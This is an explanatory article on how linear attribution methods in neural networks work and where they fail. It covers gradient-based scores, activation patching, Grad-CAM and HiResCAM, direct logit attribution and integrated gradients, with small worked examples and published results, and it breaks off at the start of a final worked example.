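# Linear attribution of hidden activations to outputs and where it breaks

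## What does it mean to credit a hidden activation for an output?

Linear attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much a value inside a neural network contributed to the network's output. Each method multiplies that value, or a change in it, by a coefficient measuring how strongly the output responds to it. Researchers use the resulting scores to find, for example, the units in an image classifier that respond to car wheels, or the few units in a language model that supply a memorized fact. The scores are exact when everything between the value and the output is linear. Real networks rarely meet this condition, and when they don't, even the meaning of "contributed" is less settled than it seems.

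### Cutting a network in two

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A hidden activation is any number, or vector of numbers, that the network computes between the input and the output. The final layer produces raw scores called logits. An image classifier produces one logit per class, and a language model produces one per token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

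Crediting a hidden activation for an output starts with splitting the network in two. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h computes the hidden activations z from the input x, and g turns z into a single number, the metric. The researcher chooses the metric, and that choice affects which activations get the most credit. For one photograph of a sports car, Leino and colleagues used the classifier's score for "sports car" as the metric, and the most influential units responded to the car's wheel and side. When they used that score minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the hard roof.

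The units at the cut depend on the architecture. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Researchers often score the whole map as one component. Language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes using the idea of a residual stream. The stream is a running sum, with one vector per token, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, with softmax weights that set how much each token contributes. MLP blocks are small ordinary networks that work on each token's vector separately, and their hidden units are the model's neurons. A last linear map turns the final stream into logits. The stream also carries information past every head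 and MLP block, so the part of a transformer above the cut receives the stream as well as the outputs of the heads at the cut.

A unit can be very active on an image and have almost no effect on the class score, so the largest activations don't necessarily deserve the most credit. Leino and colleagues tested this on VGG16, an image classifier, by keeping some of the units in a layer of 4,096, setting the rest to zero and measuring how well the model still recognised one class. They could match the full model with about 1% of the layer when they chose units by average gradient, but needed at least half when they chose by average activation. For the class "chainsaw", the full model found 14% of the examples, the best selection by gradient found 71% and the best by activation found 21%. An activation's sign also doesn't show the direction of its effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere,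 Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) points out that a ReLU's output is never negative but can lower the metric as easily as raise it.

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the obvious candidate for that activation's coefficient. It measures how much the metric changes per unit of change in the activation, for a very small change, with the rest of the layer held fixed. One backward pass, which takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, gives the gradients for every hidden activation.

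### The linear case

Suppose the upper part is linear:

m = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

The gradient with respect to zⱼ is then the weight wⱼ. Replacing zⱼ with a reference value z′ⱼ, such as zero, lowers the metric by exactly wⱼ(zⱼ − z′ⱼ), regardless of the size of the change or the values of the other activations. Summed over the layer, these products equal m(z) − m(z′), the difference between the metric at the actual activations and at the reference. Each product is therefore both the effect of intervening on zⱼ and zⱼ's fair share of the total difference. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat agreement with this result as a sanity check for any measure of a hidden unit's importance.

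*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000. The first investment contributes $105,000 of that and the second only $10,000, but the second has a much larger coefficient, so it is the better place for the next dollar. Ranking inputs by coefficient and ranking them by contribution can therefore give different orders even in a linear model. The difference does little harm there, because multiplying each coefficient by its input gives the contribution.

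### Sensitivity, effect and share

Once the upper part is nonlinear, three quantities come apart.

- **Sensitivity** is the gradient: how fast the metric moves when the activation changes slightly.
- **Effect** is the change in the metric when the reference value replaces the activation and the network recomputes everything above it.
- **Share** is the part of the total difference m(z) − m(z′) that falls to this activation, on the condition that the shares in a layer add up to the whole (completeness).

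Sensitivity, effect and share can differ even for a single ReLU. Let m = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 5), with both activations at 4 and a reference of zero for each. The metric m is 3, and at the reference it is 0. The sensitivity to z₁ is 1, so slope times activation gives 4, more than the entire output. Setting z₁ to zero brings the sum below the threshold and the metric to 0, so the effect of z₁ is 3. The effect of z₂ is also 3, so the two effects add up to 6, twice the metric's change from the reference. The shares have to add up to 3, and each activation gets 1.5 because the two play identical roles.

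The numbers 1, 3 and 1.5 are correct answers to different questions. The product, 4, is correct only as a statement about the tangent line, and it overestimates the effect by a third. The product can also underestimate an effect, because under saturation an activation can have a slope of zero and still matter a great deal.

Ancona and colleagues proved that five standard attribution methods cannot answer all these questions with one set of scores. They required the scores of any group of features, whatever its size, to add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. All five methods meet this requirement only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case they all give the same scores. The proof concerns input features, but it applies to a hidden layer if one treats the layers above it as the network. The methods fail in other cases because one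 number per unit cannot show that two units only work together. In the ReLU example, the whole output depends on the pair, so any division of it between z₁ and z₂ is a convention. Symmetry determined the division in that example, but real units are rarely symmetric, so a method that reports shares needs another rule for dividing what the units do jointly.

The reference is a choice as well. Saying that an activation contributed 3 means that the output is 3 higher than it would have been with the activation at some reference value. For images, the reference is often the activation on a black picture, and for text, the activation on an all-zero embedding (the embedding is the vector that stands for a token). Neither is neutral, since a black picture, for example, can also depict a dark room.

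### Replacing an activation and rerunning the model

Unlike shares, effects can be measured directly. The standard exercise for language models is the indirect-object task, which uses sentences about two people. For example, the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model prefers the right name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran over 100,000 such sentences through GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

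One can test whether a head matters for this by ablating it, which means overwriting its output with something uninformative and measuring how far the logit difference falls. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over similar sentences. The choice of sentences mattered because every sentence in the task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes the repetition.

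Activation patching takes the replacement from one particular contrasting prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the answer is "John". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the contrasting prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the contrasting prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value, let the later layers recompute, and record the metric.

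The effect is the difference in output between the third run and the second. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide it by the difference between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch fully restored the original behaviour.

The method is useful because it holds so much constant. Both prompts are in English, call for a name, and offer the same two names, so the parts of the model that handle those features work the same way in both runs and drop out of the comparison. Nanda patched the residual stream one layer and one position at a time and found that, in the early layers, the information about who did the giving was at the third name, the one after the comma. It moved during layers 7 and 8 and was at the final word from then on. Because both prompts call for a name, the experiment can't show how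 the model recognises that a name should come next.

The 0-to-1 score can be misleading, because a patch that merely broke the model and left both names equally likely would score 0.5. With this symmetrical pair, the logit difference runs from some value −x on the contrasting prompt to about +x on the original, so a difference of zero falls halfway. Nanda also noticed that GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence, which is a third of a typical logit difference. Averaging over pairs with the roles swapped cancels this bias.

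The result can also depend on the direction of patching. One can insert original activations into the contrasting run and look for what restores the behaviour, or insert contrasting activations into the original run and look for what breaks it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two can give different results. If a later component needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, while breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, while breaking A alone does nothing. The ReLU above needs both: removing z₁ from the full run lowers the output by 3, but adding z₁ = 4 to the reference run leaves it unchanged. Some introductions overlook this. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information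 was encoded elsewhere, but the patched activation may have encoded it and had no effect without a second activation.

Patching results also depend on the choice of contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the components that deal with the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian reveals the ones that track the language. Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, adding random noise to the subject of the sentence made the middle layers look two to five times as important at their peak as swapping in another subject did. On the indirect-object task, the two corruptions flagged different sets of heads. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads that copy the right name to the output, but patching heads one at a time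 flagged at most one of the three, whether the metric was probability or logit difference.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls activation patching the gold standard. This is true for the effect of one component on one pair of prompts under one metric, because patching measures that effect exactly by intervening on the model. It does not measure a component's importance in general or divide the total effect among components. A late head may only pass on what an early head wrote, so adding up effects across layers can count the same contribution more than once.

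### The price of exactness

Each component needs its own rerun of the model. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) count N interventions per prompt for N components, so the total grows with both the number of components and the number of prompts. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one takes only 144 reruns per prompt. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 reruns.

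Testing neurons individually requires far more reruns. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. The model has 80 layers, each with 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 neurons (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022), and each neuron counts once per token position. At a thousand reruns a second, a generous rate for a model that size, testing every node on one pair of prompts would take 31 days. Averaging over several hundred pairs would take decades.

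To reduce the compute needed for patching, Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole layers or the residual stream and splitting up only the parts that show an effect. Another option is attribution patching, which goes back to the gradient to estimate the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. This takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Nanda estimates that it takes 30,000 times less compute than patching every head of GPT-2 XL directly, but concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since nobody sensible would patch everything. Zhang and Wang report that in practice researchers run the approximation over the whole model and use direct interventions only on a short list of components. If the approximation wrongly scores a component near zero, that component never reaches the list, so nobody runs the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

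## What do saliency, gradient times activation and Grad-CAM measure?

To save compute, researchers replace patching with methods that all start from the gradient at a single point, the activations the network computed on one input. Saliency is the size of that gradient. Gradient times activation multiplies the gradient by the activation, attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between two activations, and Grad-CAM averages it over a feature map before multiplying. The scores measure different things despite their similar formulas, and Grad-CAM's averaging adds an error that does not come from nonlinearity.

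### Saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers. In a linear model, they observe, the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is not linear, so they approximate its class score near one particular image by a linear function, the first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the gradients. For a hidden activation the score is

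saliency of zⱼ = |∂m/∂zⱼ|

For a colour pixel, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three absolute gradients, one per colour channel. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. This measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to it. They still expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they entered boxes drawn from their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winning system was trained on labelled object positions and theirs was not.

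Hidden neurons, unlike pixels, don't share a scale, so their saliencies are hard to compare. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but cuts the neuron's saliency to a tenth. A ranking of neurons by saliency therefore depends partly on the arbitrary scaling of the weights. Saliency can also be high for a neuron whose activation is zero. Such a neuron contributes nothing to the current output, and its gradient only shows how the output would change if it switched on.

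### Gradient times activation

Multiplying by the activation removes both problems:

score of zⱼ = zⱼ · ∂m/∂zⱼ

In the rescaled network, the activation is ten times larger and the gradient ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. The product is zero for any neuron whose activation is zero.

Gradient times activation estimates how much the metric m would fall if unit j were set to zero. By Taylor's theorem, a small change Δ in the activation zⱼ changes m by about Δ · ∂m/∂zⱼ. Setting the unit to zero means Δ = −zⱼ, so m should fall by about zⱼ · ∂m/∂zⱼ. This is often a large change, so the estimate is reliable only if the slope stays roughly constant between zⱼ and zero. For a reference value z′ⱼ other than zero, the estimate becomes (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · ∂m/∂zⱼ.

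A ReLU network is linear near any typical input, so the metric equals the sum of the gradient times activation scores plus a constant that comes from the biases of the active units. For m = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 5) with both activations at 4, the scores add up to 8 and the constant is −5, so the metric is 3. If the upper part of the network has no biases, the constant is zero and the scores are shares that add up to the metric exactly. Even then, a single score can be far from the effect of ablation. For m = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) with activations of 3 and 2, the scores are 3 and −2, which add up to the metric of 1. Removing z₁ lowers the metric only from 1 to 0, because the ReLU's output can't be negative.

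The gradient times activation formula was first used to score inputs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), describes its link to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time under fixed rules. A common version of that method gives the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

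In transformers, Nanda multiplies each attention weight, for one head and one pair of positions, by its gradient. He describes the result as a linear approximation to zero ablation. The method needs only one prompt, so it works on any text in which a head does something interesting, and it filters out the many connections with a high attention weight but no influence on the answer. Without a second prompt for contrast, however, the scores on the indirect-object task also pick up heads that help the model predict that a name should come next.

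### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses the same Taylor estimate, but replaces zero with the activation from a contrasting prompt. In the formula below, aₒ is a component's activation on the original prompt and a꜀ is its activation on the contrasting prompt. Both are usually vectors, so the product is a dot product.

Patching the original activation into the contrasting run moves the component from a꜀ to aₒ while everything else starts from the contrasting run. The expansion therefore uses the gradient from that run:

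gain from restoring ≈ (aₒ − a꜀) · ∇m, with the gradient on the contrasting run

Patching in the other direction starts from the original run:

loss from breaking ≈ (aₒ − a꜀) · ∇m, with the gradient on the original run

The two formulas use the same activation difference and differ only in where the slope is measured, so computing both directions takes just one more backward pass. Nanda mostly uses the first.

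The two estimates can disagree for the same reason the real patches do. Suppose the metric is ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 5), with both activations at 4 on the original run and 0 on the contrasting run. The slope on the contrasting run is 0, so the estimate correctly shows no gain from restoring z₁. The slope on the original run gives the familiar overestimate, a loss of 4 instead of 3. Other metrics need only one of the activations, such as the smaller of 1 and z₁ + z₂, with both activations at 1 on the original run and 0 on the contrasting run. The slope is 1 on the contrasting run, which gives an estimated gain of 1, and 0 on the original run, which gives an estimated loss of 0. Both estimates are exact. A score of zero in one direction may therefore reflect redundancy, which the other direction can reveal.

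Because the estimate is linear, scores add up within a layer. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Real patching effects generally don't add up this way, and neither the estimates nor the real effects add up across layers. In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimate was good for the outputs of single heads and poor for the whole residual stream, where patching makes a much bigger change.

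### Grad-CAM

Image researchers often want to know where in the picture the evidence for a class lies. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), could answer this only for networks that average each final feature map into a single number and pass these averages to one linear layer. Converting VGG16 to that design meant retraining it and cost about three percentage points of accuracy. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on any convolutional network as it stands:

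1. Choose a class and run a backward pass from its logit to a convolutional layer, usually the last. Every position in every feature map now has a gradient.
2. Average the gradients of each map over its positions. With Aₖᵢ for the activation of map k at position i, and Z for the number of positions, the weight of map k is αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂m/∂Aₖᵢ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the maps, position by position.
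4. Apply a ReLU, which discards negative totals: score at position i = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖᵢ).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid, 14 by 14 for VGG16, to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

Starting from the logit matters because the softmax output flattens when the model is nearly certain. As Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) explain in *RSI-Grad-CAM*, its gradient can then be close to zero, although this can happen in any layer. The ReLU in step 4 matters because negative totals tend to mark other objects in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in locating objects rose from 60% to 75%.

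The weight αₖ is the sensitivity of the class score to map k, averaged over positions. Grad-CAM multiplies the activations by this weight, which resembles gradient times activation except that every position in a map gets the same coefficient. This can assign credit to the wrong positions even when the network is linear.

Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so it can credit a position that doesn't affect the metric. For example, if a feature map has two positions with activations (1, 3) and the metric equals the first activation, the gradients are (1, 0). Gradient times activation gives (1, 0), which is right because removing the first activation lowers the metric by 1 and removing the second does nothing. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and returns (0.5, 1.5), which gives the second position three times as much credit as the first. If the gradients were instead 1 and −1, their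 average would be zero, and the map would contribute nothing to the explanation even though both positions affect the metric.

Averaging the gradients discards the relation between where a map is active and where its activation affects the output. Before the ReLU, a map's total Grad-CAM score differs from its total gradient times activation by Z times the covariance between gradients and activations. In the example, the total is 2 for Grad-CAM and 1 for gradient times activation.

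Grad-CAM and gradient times activation agree if the gradient is the same at every position in a map. This is true at the last convolutional layer of the networks CAM was designed for, which include widely used designs such as ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet. The metric there depends on map k only through its average, multiplied by a weight wₖ, so the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position and averaging doesn't change it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that Grad-CAM, CAM and gradient times activation give identical maps at this layer after the usual rescaling. The proof doesn't cover the earlier layers of a ResNet, or VGG16, whose dense layers have a separate weight for every position.

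### Credit for what the model cannot see

Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and sums over the feature maps, so it is gradient times activation displayed as an image. If the last convolutional layer feeds a single linear layer, these products are the terms the network adds to compute the class score, so the map is exact apart from the bias. With several dense layers on top, HiResCAM is again a first-order estimate and is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

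They compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with the pooling removed and a single linear layer at the end. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations that the model used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 across 20 classes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction, because its map defines the correct locations for these networks. For two lung abnormalities in chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it seem that the same model had relied on the heart and the body wall.

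A more direct test uses a network that receives no information from part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG16 with all the weights that read the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps fixed at zero. Each of the remaining rows depends on a fairly large area of the image, so only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of test images correctly, compared with 71.5% when those weights were not fixed at zero.

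The researchers then made 200 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. No correct explanation could highlight the second animal. They divided the Euclidean norm of each map inside the strip by the norm of the whole map. Grad-CAM's ratio was 22.7% on spliced photographs and 21.6% on generated images, while HiResCAM's was zero on both.

Ablation-CAM, another method in the comparison, sets each feature map to zero instead of using gradients, measures how far the class score falls, and uses the relative drop as the map's weight. It still placed about 21% in the blind strip. Replacing the linear approximation with a real intervention hardly helped, because the method still applies a single weight to the whole map.

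Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including the half that cannot affect the network's output. This is partly because, with random weights, the sum at a position in that half is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The proof covers only untrained networks with one linear layer on top, so the experiment on the trained network is the stronger evidence.

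In this test, HiResCAM leaves the bottom 61% of the picture blank, although only 24% of the picture has no influence on the network's output. Its scores for the feature maps are correct, since the lower rows there have no influence. The error comes from enlarging the map, which treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly under it. Pixels lower in the picture still affect the influential rows through the convolutions, so a correct score for a hidden activation may not be correct for the pixels under it.

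### The case for Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues reported several kinds of evidence for Grad-CAM. On VGG16, boxes drawn from its maps located objects with an error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes from saliency maps. They also compared the maps with occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the change in the score. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than for any earlier method they tried but low in absolute terms. Finally, they trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the Grad-CAM maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the pictures, accuracy on a fair test set rose from 82% to 90%.

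However, locating objects well is weak evidence about the averaging step, because replacing the average gradient with the maximum changed the localisation error only from 59.7% to 60.0%. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never count as a measure of correctness, because a model may recognise trains by their tracks, and an accurate map would then highlight the tracks. In their experiments, Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM, and crowdworkers judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM spreads the highlight beyond the area the model used, which helps when outlining a whole dog but is misleading if the model used only the ears.

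Yang and Kim (2019) provide better evidence in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted objects into scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. The object was essential to the first model and nearly irrelevant to the second, and Grad-CAM showed this difference most clearly among the saliency methods. They also designed dog-shaped patches that left the model's logits almost unchanged. Most methods, including gradient times input, still gave these patches a much higher score in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

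But all their models were ResNet-50s, and at the last layer of a ResNet, Grad-CAM equals gradient times activation because averaging the gradients has no effect. The experiments therefore support multiplying gradients by late hidden activations instead of pixels, which makes sense if the network has already discarded much of what it doesn't use by that layer. They don't test the averaging. The same applies to any other success of last-layer Grad-CAM on a ResNet. In networks where averaging does have an effect, there is little reason to prefer Grad-CAM to HiResCAM for explaining a prediction.

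### Direct logit attribution

In a transformer, the residual stream offers a route along which gradient times activation is almost exact. The final stream r is the sum of everything that the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP blocks wrote to it. Before the last linear map produces the logits, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division by σ is linear, so one can fold it into a single vector u for each token. The token's logit is then

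m = (r · u)/σ + constant = Σ꜀ (c · u)/σ + constant

where the sum runs over all components c. Direct logit attribution gives each component the score (c · u)/σ. To explain the preference for "Mary" over "John", u is the vector for "Mary" minus the vector for "John".

Direct logit attribution is gradient times activation with two restrictions. It keeps only the direct path from a head's output to the logits, while the full gradient also includes paths through later heads and MLP blocks. It also treats σ as a fixed number, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes as a widely used trick. Under these restrictions the gradient is u/σ, and its product with c is the score. Nanda notes that the difference between a component's scores on two prompts amounts to patching that component along the direct path alone.

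Fixing σ changes what the gradient times activation scores add up to. With σ fixed, they add up to the logit minus the constant. If σ may vary, they add up to zero over all the components, whatever the logit is. This is because doubling the whole stream also doubles σ and leaves the normalised stream unchanged, so the true gradient is zero in the direction of r. Nanda ran into this problem with attribution patching. Normalisation made it work badly on the residual stream near the final layer, where he had expected it to work almost perfectly.

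The direct path therefore yields complete shares of the logit, but each share only estimates the component's direct effect, because removing a component changes σ. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small. Using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, they subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's score. On average, the error was 49% of the size of the real direct effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm, the error fell to zero, as the algebra requires.

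The same algebra indicates when the error is large. If σ′ is the standard deviation after the component's removal, the direct effect minus the score equals

((r − c) · u) × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The error is the rest of the logit multiplied by the fractional change in scale. Suppose the other components supply 15 units of a logit and removing one head shrinks σ by 2%. The logit then rises by about 0.3 even if the head contributed nothing to it directly. The same change in scale moves a logit difference of 3 by only 0.06. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, so their 49% may overstate the error for logit differences. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared direct readings of individual neurons with direct effects from patching and found that they differed only in magnitude.

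The shares apply to logits, not probabilities. When there are two candidates, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference between them can raise the favoured one's probability from 50% to 88%, but only from 98% to 99.7%. *IG-Lens* (2026) makes this objection to direct logit attribution and instead divides up the probability itself by integrating gradients through the softmax.

A more serious limit is that the direct score counts only a head's direct path to the output. On the indirect-object task, certain heads in layers 7 and 8 steer later heads toward the right name, which those later heads copy to the output. A head that works only through others gets a direct score near zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

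## What changes when gradients are integrated along a path?

Saliency, gradient times activation and Grad-CAM use the gradient at one point, so they do not account for how it changes between that point and the reference. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the input. Its scores add up to the full change in the metric even if the network is nonlinear, so they are shares of that change rather than sensitivities or effects. However, the shares depend on the path, and at a hidden layer there is more than one reasonable path.

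### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed the method for inputs such as pixels. It starts from a reference input x′, such as a black picture, and blends it step by step into the actual input x. The score of input i is its average gradient over all the blends, multiplied by its total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′)

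Suppose again that m = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 5), with both activations at 4 and a reference of zero. The sum is 8α at a fraction α of the way along the path, so the slope is 0 until α reaches 5/8 and 1 afterwards. The average slope is therefore 3/8, and each activation gets 4 × 3/8 = 1.5. Gradient times activation gave each 4 because it applied the final slope to the whole distance. Averaging also helps in the opposite case, where a clipped unit has zero slope at the input, because the unit gets credit for the part of the path on which it still had an effect.

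In practice, a sum over evenly spaced blends of the reference and the input approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in the metric. This check only catches numerical error, because any path from the reference to the input passes it if the steps are small enough.

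Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the metric differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores add up to m(x) − m(x′).
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
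- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and equal values, in both the input and the reference, get equal scores.

Gradient times input violates sensitivity wherever the metric is flat at the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit with its value on a reference input, violate implementation invariance. Both replace gradients with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold in general.

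### Three ways to score a hidden layer

The simplest adaptation, internal influence, drops the multiplication and measures average sensitivity. Leino and colleagues average the gradient ∂m/∂zⱼ over inputs that the researcher chooses, which can be a single image, all images of a class, or the blends between a reference and an input. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends this method to whole routes through a transformer by averaging the product of the gradients along each route. Among the attention heads and skip connections on the most influential routes, about three quarters were skip connections, which copy a token's vector to the next layer.

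Conductance, by Dhamdhere and colleagues, follows the credit that integrated gradients gives the inputs and measures how much of it flows through each hidden unit. The original formula adds up a separate integral for every input:

conductance of zⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Computing this was slow enough that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their main ablation experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula. Because xᵢ changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ as α goes from 0 to 1, the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ) over the inputs is just the rate at which zⱼ changes along the path. Hence

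conductance of zⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂m/∂zⱼ)(dzⱼ/dα) dα

To compute it, we run the network on each blend, multiply each unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous blend, and add up the products. This takes about as long as ordinary integrated gradients.

The second formula also makes completeness easy to prove. Summing the conductances of all units in the layer and moving the sum inside the integral gives the integrand Σⱼ (∂m/∂zⱼ)(dzⱼ/dα). By the chain rule, this is dm/dα, the rate at which the metric changes along the path, and its integral from 0 to 1 is m(x) − m(x′). The proof requires that the input affect the metric only through that layer. In a transformer, the conductances of one layer's attention heads don't add up to the total, because the residual stream carries information past them.

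The third option treats the hidden layer as if it were the input. It takes the activations z′ on the reference and z on the actual input, draws a straight line between them, and applies the formula for integrated gradients to the upper part of the network:

score of zⱼ = (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂zⱼ dα, with the gradient at z′ + α(z − z′)

These scores are also complete, since the path has the same endpoints, but the lower part of the network no longer determines the activations between them.

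Research on language models uses all three ideas or close variants of them. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses conductance to measure how much each token position matters at each layer, and *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies it to models that rank search results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled option but notes that recent benchmarks use slightly different techniques. Some of these techniques score a circuit's connections as well as its units.

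*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) integrates the gradient as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. If the rest of the layer stays at its actual values, this integral equals the effect of setting the neuron to zero, which a single rerun of the model would measure exactly. If the whole layer rises together, the integral is the neuron's share of the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. The two results can differ greatly, so a paper that reports "integrated gradients" for neurons needs to specify which activations were varied.

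### A worked example

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = x and h₂ = x². The metric is their product, m = h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both units and the metric rise from 0 to 1.

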